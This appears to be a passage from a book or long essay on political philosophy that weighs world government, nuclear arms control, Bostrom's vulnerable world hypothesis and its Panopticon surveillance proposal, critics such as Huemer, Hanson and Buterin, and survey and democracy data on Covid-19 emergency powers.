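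In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported a preventive war a Communist invention. In a BBC interview six years later he admitted it was true. He said he had hoped the Soviets would back down, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Russell later led marches against nuclear weapons, but his earlier position had some logic to it. Suppose that a war in 1948 would have killed 20 million people, and that a later war, with both sides heavily armed, would kill 500 million. If a threat had a 30 per cent chance of starting the early war, it would cause 6 million deaths on average. Waiting would cause more if the chance of the later war was above 1.2 per cent. Russell thought that without a world government the later war was almost certain.

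The calculation has a serious flaw, because it assumes that the threat, or a victory, would end the danger for good. The winners would have had to stop every other country from ever building a bomb, including countries that hated them for what they had just done. A Soviet signature would not have made the new government legitimate either, because a state that joins to avoid atomic attack consents only in the way that Hobbes's conquered subjects consent.

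### A soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant had considered a world state 150 years earlier. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he agreed with Hobbes that states without a common law live in something like a state of nature. He thought a world republic was the rational solution, but because states did not want one, he settled for a league of free states that would keep the peace among themselves without a common ruler.

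Kant also thought that separate states, even hostile ones, were better than a single power that had absorbed all the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would crush the seeds of goodness and then collapse into anarchy. If he is right, people who give up their freedom to a world ruler would gain safety only briefly, if at all.

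Kant's claim about collapse is less convincing now. An eighteenth-century emperor might wait months for news of a rebellion, but a modern government can hear of one in minutes and have troops there the next day. A world despotism might therefore last much longer than Kant expected, which makes the other half of his fear, the despotism itself, more serious.

John Rawls repeated the argument in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He defined a world government as a single regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. He thought it would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions and peoples constantly fought for their freedom. He cited Kant and gave little further argument.

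Size alone cannot be the reason. India has more people than the whole world had in 1795, with many languages and religions, and it is neither a despotism nor in a general civil war. But Indians can vote out their government, and some can emigrate. A world state might hold elections too, but if they stopped, it would be as hard to escape as Bostrom's singleton.

The objection counts more against Russell than against Baruch. Rawls accepted that peoples could form cooperative organisations, and an authority that owned uranium mines but could not tax, legislate or raise an army would have had far less power than the despotism he feared. He also held that liberal peoples would have to keep some nuclear weapons to hold off "outlaw states". His approach avoids despotism, but it keeps weapons that the 1946 plan was meant to abolish and lets their owners decide which states are outlaws.

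The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes "negarchy", an order in which members restrain one another and nobody commands, as an alternative to both a world ruler and separate armed states. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he agrees with Hobbes that anarchy becomes intolerable once people can easily destroy each other, but he thinks a ruler is dangerous for much the same reason, because nothing restrains it. His main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War, when the states had bound themselves into a union but no single body in it controlled all the armed force.

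Two nuclear rivals could, for example, store their warheads away from their missiles and post guards at each other's stores. Neither could then prepare an attack without the other noticing, and the arrangement would not involve a world government. The consultants' plan to spread the Authority's plants around the world relied on a similar balance.

Mutual restraint still needs an answer to Baruch's question about who decides when the members disagree. As with any division of power, much depends on what happens if nobody agrees. Disagreement prevents the launch of a missile that two countries must fire together, but it also lets a violator continue if five countries must agree to stop it. Deudney's approach works best where members can agree in advance on restraints that stay in place when they fall out. It helps less once someone has broken those restraints, and Deudney's own example ended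 in a civil war.

### The treaty that came later

The world eventually got a much weaker system. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. States still own their uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors. If the agency reports a violation, the case goes to the Security Council, where the five permanent members still have vetoes.

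This is very close to the arrangement the consultants called hopeless, but it has worked far better than they predicted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. In 2025 nine countries had them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

However, the failures were the kind the consultants and Baruch had expected. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. North Korea made plutonium in its own reactor, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and the panel closed.

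The treaty does not show that states restrain themselves without a powerful overseer, either. Japan and West Germany could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States had promised to defend them, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes in the 1970s. Much of the enforcement came from a superpower that answered to none of these countries. Baruch's Authority would have had more formal power than the inspection agency has, but states would at least have had a share in running it. On Pettit's account of freedom, states were not obviously freer under the system they got than they would have been under Baruch's.

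The 1946 plan was meant to prevent atomic war, not just to limit the number of countries with bombs. The absence of nuclear war since the Soviet test in 1949 is weaker evidence than it seems that the plan was unnecessary. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 2 per cent, so the risk was probably lower. But if it had been 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 46 per cent. A continuing risk of 1 per cent a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not within about 70 years.

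The record is therefore evidence against the consultants' claim that national control could not work at all, and against Russell's near-certainty that war would come. It does not show that the risk people have accepted in place of a world authority is small. It also does not show that the authority would have been safer, because nobody found a way to set it up without one side trusting the other first.

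We can also learn little from it about dangers that are easier to create. The treaty has survived several failures because a bomb programme takes a government years, and because governments with bombs have so far been afraid to use them against each other. Barnard and colleagues knew that their own plan depended heavily on the scarcity of uranium. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, protecting the world from its misuse would be "vastly more difficult".

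## Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made an atomic bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. No authority could have guarded the world's glass as the American consultants hoped to guard its uranium. Bostrom asks what a civilisation would need to survive such an invention, and one of his answers is a system that watches everyone all the time.

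### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms or do moderate harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have not drawn a black one yet, which he puts down to luck rather than careful policy.

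In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that nuclear bombs are easy to make. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the American government shut every university physics department, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and some would guess correctly. In the optimistic scenario, after bombs had destroyed a few cities, the government might confiscate glass and batteries and shoot people on the spot for keeping them. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

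The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
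2. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few (the apocalyptic residual) would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent would be about 1.2 billion people today, which is far short of extinction. He chose this threshold because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept far more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

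### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Example | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people want mass destruction and can cause it | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Many people each gain from doing a little damage | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
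| 0 | Surprising strangelets | An invention has a hidden danger | Caution, which may not be enough |

"Easy nukes" counts as a vulnerability because hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city, even though no single bomber could destroy civilisation. A more destructive weapon could be harder to make and still count. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities might well survive, but if they could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

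"Safe first strike" involves governments rather than lone bombers. In the Cold War, submarines carrying nuclear missiles discouraged surprise attacks because the victim could still hit back. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had good reason to strike first. Ruth and Sam faced the same problem on their neighbouring farms. "Worse global warming" needs no aggressor. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and farming might heat the world by 15 or 20 degrees, though no single driver would make a noticeable difference.

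Strangelets are particles that might, in theory, turn ordinary matter into strange matter and so destroy the Earth. Physicists think the chance of an experiment doing this is negligible, but their calculations could contain a mistake. The designers of an American bomb test in 1954 expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

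A guardian might not help with a danger like that. Bostrom puts a disaster in this category only if well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead. A guardian that trusted the same calculations would have approved the experiment too.

### Why milder remedies fall short

Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would never fulfil its potential. Bostrom does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. He thinks this approach can gain time but can't solve the problem if protection stays much harder than destruction.

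Another remedy is to change what people want, which a few philosophers have suggested doing by biological means. But reducing the number of people who want to destroy the world would help little. Suppose there are 8,000 of them, and a new weapon would devastate civilisation if enough people used it. The number needed is between 1 and 10,000, but nobody knows where, so the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 are treated as equally likely. There is then a 98 per cent chance that 8,000 people are enough. If half of them changed their minds, there would still be a 90 per cent chance that the remaining 4,000 are enough. Bostrom reasons in this way that halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

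Threats of punishment don't deter people who accept their own destruction, and controls on materials come too late if everyone already has glass and batteries. The remaining option for easy nukes is to stop people while they are still preparing, so the state must be able to see what they are doing.

Domestic surveillance does much less to prevent a first strike, since the state running it is also the state that might attack. It could even make things worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars relied on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their people. The remedy for this risk is a world institution that can make states disarm and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, and that might keep some nuclear weapons of its own.

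Some dangers would require both remedies. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that did not watch its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if the country is well run and refuses surveillance because its constitution protects privacy. The guardian could then overrule that country's courts and voters.

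### The freedom tag

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. The original panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which an unseen guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.

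If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In another version, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymised clip, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it deserves investigation.

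Bostrom writes that if the cost of the system fell to about $140 per person per year, it could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that would come to $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. That saving would also give governments a reason to use it for much more than guarding against doomsday weapons.

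On Berlin's account of freedom, the tag might take away fairly little. Its wearers could still travel, argue and marry as they liked, but they would always be observed. Bostrom acknowledges that people might become "more guarded and blandly conventional" and that those with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. On Pettit's account the loss is far larger, because whoever ran the system would know almost everything about the people trying to control it.

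Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. People who oppose an act may still disagree about how to prevent it. Even if 99 per cent of people opposed bombing cities, 40 per cent might refuse to wear a camera, and the system requires everyone to wear one.

Like Hobbes's peacekeeping, making people wear the freedom tag would mostly not be paternalism, but some of those who refused would be like the smokers on the ship. The guardian couldn't exempt them, because it couldn't tell which refusers were harmless without watching them.

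### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom calls his case for the Panopticon a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that counts in favour of something but that other reasons may outweigh. He gives no overall verdict, though readers sometimes think he wants governments to adopt it. He deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name, but he says almost nothing about the drawbacks because, he says, they are already well known.

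His practical suggestions are much milder. A few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so people would not need their own machines. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms, and funding bodies could ask whether a line of research would help bioterrorists.

Still, Bostrom thinks these measures cover only some of the dangers, and that very effective policing and strong global governance may be the only *general* protection. He argues that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason to want them. He adds that one superpower could meet the need for global governance if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Legitimacy would be desirable for other reasons, but the hypothesis does not require it. Such a superpower would be very close to the "irresistible" authority that Russell wanted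 in 1946.

### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Bostrom predicts that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions detaining anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. The two policies are nearly the same, because people just over that threshold would include about 99 innocent people for each plotter.

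Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 such people. The number of innocent people the state would detain along with them depends on the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless people the system wrongly flags.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people detained | Innocent people per plotter |
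|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |

So a test that wrongly flags only one harmless person in a thousand would miss the hundred-to-one ratio by a factor of ten. It would detain 8 million people, not far short of the world's present prison population of about 11 million.

The table assumes the system judges each person once, but the freedom tag would judge everyone continuously. If it had a 0.01 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each person on any given day, it would flag 800,000 innocent people a day and about 290 million at least once over a year. Most of them might only have to answer a few questions from a freedom officer, but officers would see so many false alarms that they might stop taking real ones seriously.

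The system would also have to catch almost every plotter. If it caught 99 per cent of the 8,000, 80 would get through. With easy nukes, that could mean 80 ruined cities. If a single plotter could kill everyone, a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 would require the system to miss no more than about one in 76,000. The system could miss fewer plotters by treating weaker signs as suspicious, but it would then stop more innocent people.

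Bostrom suggests a gentler version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags, and nobody goes to prison on suspicion. This would be much better for the 800,000, but it would protect everyone else only if the plotters were on the list.

### Building it before anyone sees the danger

Bostrom argues that there may be no time to build the surveillance system if we wait for clear evidence of a black ball. He imagines that a laboratory publishes a paper and, a week later, a blogger works out how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system on this scale would take many years to build. International agreements can take decades. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet they kept most of their weapons.

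Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. This would closely resemble the idle guardian described in the first section, which could interfere with anyone but doesn't. He admits that it would be "turnkey totalitarianism", and that having it ready might make oppression more likely even if its builders never meant to activate it.

The argument about timing also makes it hard to say when anyone could dismantle the system. If people should build it before they can see a danger, not seeing one is no reason to take it down.

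A calculation like the one about Locke's lions can test whether a guardian is worth having. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a guardian and 2 per cent with one, but that the guardian adds a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If we ignore all other drawbacks, including the expense and the loss of privacy, the guardian is worth having only if tyranny is less than (10 − 2) ÷ 5 = 1.6 times as bad as the catastrophe. If the guardian cut the risk of catastrophe only to 7 per cent, the limit would be (10 − 7) ÷ 5 = 0.6. A mediocre guardian is therefore a very poor choice, because a surveillance system can miss plotters and still be good enough to keep a tyrant in power.

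The case for a guardian then depends heavily on which catastrophe it prevents. If it prevents extinction, many people would say that even permanent tyranny is less than 1.6 times as bad. But Bostrom's hypothesis concerns disasters that could kill 15 per cent of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild. A tyranny that never ends could easily be more than 1.6 times as bad as that. This lower threshold makes the world more likely to count as vulnerable, but it weakens the case for risking lock-in to gain protection.

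Bostrom has a good reply to part of this: governments that build nothing now may build something worse in a panic later. Suppose building the guardian calmly now would remove a 3 per cent chance that a panicking government would later create a tyranny. The guardian then adds only 2 percentage points to the overall chance of tyranny, and the limit rises from 1.6 to 4. Whether governments give back the powers they take in a crisis is partly a factual question, and the Covid-19 pandemic provides some evidence.

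### Could surveillance protect liberty?

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but is extremely reluctant to accept the Panopticon. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats and give strong guarantees of privacy and other freedoms. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, and he is surprised by how little harm Apple and similar companies seem to have done with that knowledge.

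The comparison with Apple is less encouraging than it seems, because a worldwide guardian would have prisons and no competitors. Apple's customers can buy another phone, and courts can overrule the company. Nielsen finds it hopeful that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight or competition, since this leaves obvious room for improvement. But he also thinks surveillance is naturally more of a monopoly than computing, which makes competition hard to arrange.

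Bostrom mentions one possible safeguard, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system operates. Suppose there are five parties, each with a 20 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. If they are independent, the chance that all five become corrupt is about 0.03 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single official. But if one government appoints all five, the chance could be close to 20 per cent again.

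The five could also block a genuine warning. If each wrongly refuses 2 per cent of requests, at least one will wrongly refuse about 10 per cent of the time, which would be too often for some black balls.

### A libertarian's problem

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, is sympathetic to libertarianism and for a long time knew of no very strong argument against it. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) presents one he finds hard to answer. He argues that free societies have more crime, but that this has mattered little because a criminal acting alone could not do much damage. But technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can still use nearly all of it for bad purposes. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything at little cost, and among 8 billion people, at least one will want to.

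Huemer considers three responses. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but there may be too many, and people may not recognise them all in time. People could build defences, but he expects attackers to keep the advantage. Or everyone, especially government officials, could live under close observation. He asks readers to fill in the fourth item on his list, "A better alternative . . . ?"

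He defends only what he calls "a pretty intrusive state", not concentration camps or censorship. Huemer wants the observers to watch officials too, but somebody would have to control the observers.

Bostrom calculates that if humanity lasts another million years, there could be 100 trillion future lives, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. His estimate also omits the possibility that the intrusive state becomes a permanent tyranny, which those trillions of people would have to live under.

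### Is the danger growing?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the trend that Huemer relies on. Many people in the technology industry think that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage. Hanson had never seen a data series showing this for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that someone working alone could kill no more people than a person could 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked for a strong trend and found none.

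This is a fair challenge to the claim that the record already shows rising danger, but it is weaker evidence about a black ball, which would break the trend. In the spring of 1945 the heaviest bomb in use weighed about 10 tonnes. That August a single bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, a jump that no one would have predicted from the sizes of earlier bombs.

Nielsen imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where ordinary fires cannot burn. Its inhabitants would have no reason to fear fire until their chemists learned enough to start one, which might then burn everything it reached. He has not worked out the chemistry in detail, but the example shows that a long record without disaster can be due more to ignorance than to safety.

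Hanson makes a better objection when he cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". Extreme but unlikely stories can support either more government or less, and weighing them against each other is very hard. Bostrom looks for new benefits of global governance but sets aside its costs because they are familiar. Hanson replies that people should look just as hard for new costs. This matters because a few percentage points on either side of the trade-off above can reverse the answer, and nobody can estimate them reliably.

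### Who wants to destroy the world

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment for the journal *Global Policy*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The group's membership can change, and Ćirković thinks totalitarianism creates many of its members. The title refers to a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If oppression makes people want to end the world, a surveillance state could produce the people it exists to catch, and then use them to justify more surveillance.

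By Bostrom's own reasoning, a somewhat larger residual would make little difference in a world with no protection, where there are probably already enough attackers to cause a catastrophe. The increase matters much more once a surveillance system stops nearly all attackers. A system with a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 8,000 plotters has only an 81 per cent chance of stopping all of 16,000. If the system had turned the other 8,000 into plotters, it would have nearly doubled the remaining risk, from 10 to 19 per cent.

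But a novel is weak evidence for an effect of that size. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, formed in a democracy. Ćirković claims only that totalitarianism accounts for a significant part of the residual. That may well be true, but nobody knows how large a part.

Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. If it worked, this would be an alternative to watching everyone. But the apocalyptic residual could use the same map to find the black balls. Nielsen describes an interview in which the bomb designer Ted Taylor hinted at how simple a crude nuclear weapon could be, after which another physicist worked out a design. Whoever made the map would therefore have to keep parts of it secret, and the public can't easily check secret science.

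### Defence instead of control

Some supporters of rapid progress would answer Huemer by proposing faster research. If a dangerous technology tends to arrive ten years before its antidote, doubling the pace of research cuts the gap to five. But an antidote protects people only once it reaches them, and a vaccine has to reach billions, while an attacker may need to use a weapon only once. If making and distributing the antidote takes another ten years, the dangerous period falls only from 20 years to 15.

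These critics are more convincing about the guardian itself. Governments have carried out many of the deadliest massacres in history, often against their own people. A world state would also have reasons to keep dangerous weapons for itself and to suppress even useful inventions that threatened its power.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to be more selective about what they invent. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that profit-maximising companies will not automatically choose the right direction. He calls his programme "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, and the *d* also stands for decentralised and democratic. The programme has much in common with Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin wants to spread protective technology widely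 so that people depend less on a central protector.

This option is by far the most attractive for freedom. A good air filter makes its owner safer without anyone watching the neighbours, and no official can use it to silence a critic. The option also largely avoids paternalism, since people who would rather take the risk can often decline the protection without stopping others from using it.

Huemer is doubtful mainly because destroying things is usually easier and cheaper than protecting them. He recalls that when the Soviet Union considered a missile shield, the United States said it would simply build more missiles. A given number of missiles cost less than a system to shoot them down.

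Defence has better prospects against disease. Suppose that each person who catches a new virus infects three others. If filters, ventilation and masks prevent 70 per cent of those infections, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. These measures also work against unanticipated viruses, which partly answers Huemer's worry about unknown threats. But if someone designed a virus that each person passed to ten others, the same measures would still let it spread to three. They also wouldn't protect a city from an easily made nuclear bomb.

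Defences also need funding. Markets undersupply many of them because they are public goods, and Nielsen points out that both Bostrom and Buterin leave open how to make protective work profitable. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. Such a tax would need only an ordinary government to collect it, not a guardian that watches everybody.

Buterin has since applied the idea more directly to concentrated power. His essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) responds to the vulnerable world hypothesis by name. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* quotes him as wanting defences that are "open and available to everyone", and describes his proposal to "mandate more diffusion" by forcing companies to share technology. This would also require state power, although the aim is to keep any one company or government from gaining too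 much power.

Vitalik Buterin's latest criticism is of "Plan C", a strategy he discusses in reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Under this plan, safety-minded AI companies would gain a lead over rivals they trust less, then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin thinks this could make even the safety-minded companies distrust each other, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He would rather spread defensive capacity, make more AI models openly available, and split other models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), presumably so that no single holder could use them alone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) also lists cryptographic checks and international oversight among his proposals.

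Buterin does not rely on defence alone, however. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) also proposes a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale AI hardware. The chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, which could approve only all of them or none. This would be a narrow kind of guardian, and nobody could use it to single out one company or country.

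Open models are harder to reconcile with the vulnerable world hypothesis. They would let people check and compete with the most powerful companies, and help them develop vaccines and find security flaws. But they would also be available to the apocalyptic residual, and nobody could take them back. Wide access therefore makes people safer only where a new tool helps defenders more than attackers. That seems plausible for software that its owners can repair quickly, but much less plausible for a weapon that needs to work only once.

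## Emergency powers in the Covid-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, governments told about half the world's population to stay at home. Many also closed borders, banned gatherings and used phones to trace people's contacts. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that more governments declared a state of emergency at the same time than ever before. A state of emergency gives the executive extra powers, usually at the expense of the legislature and the courts, and the powers are supposed to be temporary.

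Covid-19 was not an existential risk. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is nearly eighty times higher. Governments could also see from the daily figures whether their rules were working, and a lockdown can succeed even if some people break it. A guardian against a doomsday weapon would have no such figures, and a single person who evaded it could cause the catastrophe.

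The pandemic provides evidence about how readily frightened people give up their rights and what governments do with the powers they gain, but not about whether a guardian would work.

### What people said they would give up

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. The researchers added questions to a weekly survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries, from March 2020 to January 2021. In the first weeks they also ran a longer survey of 13,352 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea. For the main question, people rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms "during a crisis like the current one" for the health and well-being of society. The researchers counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing.

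At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 per cent of respondents were willing. The figure was 83 per cent in China, about 61 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in Japan. Some Chinese respondents may not have felt free to say no, and the researchers left some questions about democracy out of the survey in China because they were too sensitive.

In the longer survey, about 72 per cent of respondents would give up their own rights and 71 per cent would strictly limit other people's rights. Respondents could consent to losing their own rights, but not on behalf of anyone else. Those who would limit other people's rights could still appeal to the harm principle, as the majority on the ship could, because an infected person endangers others. Some rules were closer to paternalism. Turkey, for example, ordered people aged 65 and over to stay at home, partly to protect them and partly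 to keep hospital beds free.

The longer survey also tried to put a price on liberty. It asked how many lives a policy would have to save, out of every 100 people who would otherwise die of Covid-19, before the respondent would support it. These were the average answers among people who had not read the extra health information described below:

| Policy | Lives saved per 100 deaths |
|---|---|
| Recommend that people stay at home | 43 |
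| Track the phones of people who test positive | 49 |
| Arrest people who are outside without permission | 52 |
| Track everyone's phone | 55 |

The order of these policies is more informative than the numbers, which should not be taken literally. People wanted a recommendation, which forces nobody to do anything, to save almost as many lives as a policy of arrests, probably because many of them chose a number near the middle of the scale. Tracking everyone was slightly harder for them to accept than arresting people, and Bostrom's freedom tag would track everyone far more closely than a phone does.

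### Fear and social position

People who were more worried about the virus were more willing to give up rights. Alsan and colleagues tested in two ways whether the worry caused the willingness. They compared weeks in which local deaths rose with weeks in which they fell, and they ran an experiment in which a random half of the respondents outside China saw information on how fast the virus could spread, how it could overwhelm hospitals and how distancing could help.

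The researchers measured worry in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. An increase of one standard deviation raised the share willing to give up their own rights by 10.5 percentage points using the first method and 16 using the second. It raised the share willing to suspend democratic procedures by 23 and 14 points, respectively.

The experiment had a much smaller effect than these figures suggest. The information raised worry by only about 0.13 of a standard deviation, so it raised willingness to give up rights by about 0.13 × 16 = 2 points. The information may also have convinced some people that restrictions work, so fear may not explain the whole effect. The similar result from local deaths makes it more likely that fear played a part.

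Disadvantaged people were less willing to give up rights. The poorest quarter were 14 points less willing than the richest quarter, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than White Americans. Poorer people often lose more income in a lockdown, but lost income can't be the whole explanation, because Black Americans were also less willing to give up privacy. South Koreans who had fled the North, or whose close relatives had, were also less willing to give up rights. Supporters of the party in power were more willing.

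This pattern fits Pettit's account of freedom, since people with little influence over the state have more reason to fear its unchecked power. It also matters for the choice of tie-breaker, because if a majority vote decides how strong a guardian should be, the people who trust the state most may outvote those it is most likely to mistreat. The online surveys reached too few very poor people, but reweighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

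Between March and mid-June 2020, people became less willing to give up rights as cases and worries fell. The researchers conclude that countries need safeguards so that restrictions end when a crisis does. A permanent guardian would face this problem all the time. If it prevented every catastrophe, people would have less and less reason to be afraid, and it would probably lose the support it started with. It would then have to give up its powers or keep them against people's wishes.

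### What governments did

Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, looked for abuses of emergency power in 144 countries between March and December 2020. They worked with V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy. They counted a lockdown as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced, so their approach is closer to Pettit's account than to Berlin's. A strict lockdown that parliament has to renew takes away a lot of negative liberty, but a milder one under a government that can rule by decree indefinitely may involve more domination.

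| Violation | Countries |
|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | 90 |
| Emergency measures without a time limit | 51 |
| Official disinformation about the virus | 39 |
| Severe limits on the legislature | 29 |
| Discrimination | 24 |
| Breaches of rights that no emergency may suspend, such as freedom from torture | 11 |
| Widespread violence in enforcing the rules | 6 |

Only 14 countries had no violations. Dictatorships had more on average, but many democracies had some too. The figure for the media is probably too high as a measure of the pandemic's effect, because some of the indicators also reflect how free the press was in general.

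Edgell and colleagues found no link between a country's overall score and its reported deaths from Covid-19. Lockdowns may still have saved lives, since the score mostly leaves them out. It mainly covers additional measures, such as silencing journalists and sidelining parliament, which governments often also justified as saving lives. Countries that restricted the media did report fewer deaths, but the researchers suspect that their governments were hiding deaths. A guardian that controlled the news could make its own record look better in the same way.

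The abuses became less common. A follow-up study, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), found that the number of countries with major violations fell from 37 in spring 2020 to 19 a year later, while the number with none rose from 17 to 34. Courts helped in some places. Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had dissolved parliament illegally, and parliament went back to work. Most elections also went ahead on schedule. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* counted 80 that governments postponed between February 2020 and February 2022, and about twice as many held on time.

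### Do emergencies damage democracies?

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, before the pandemic. Their paper *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59 per cent, which suggests that the estimate depends on the method of analysis.

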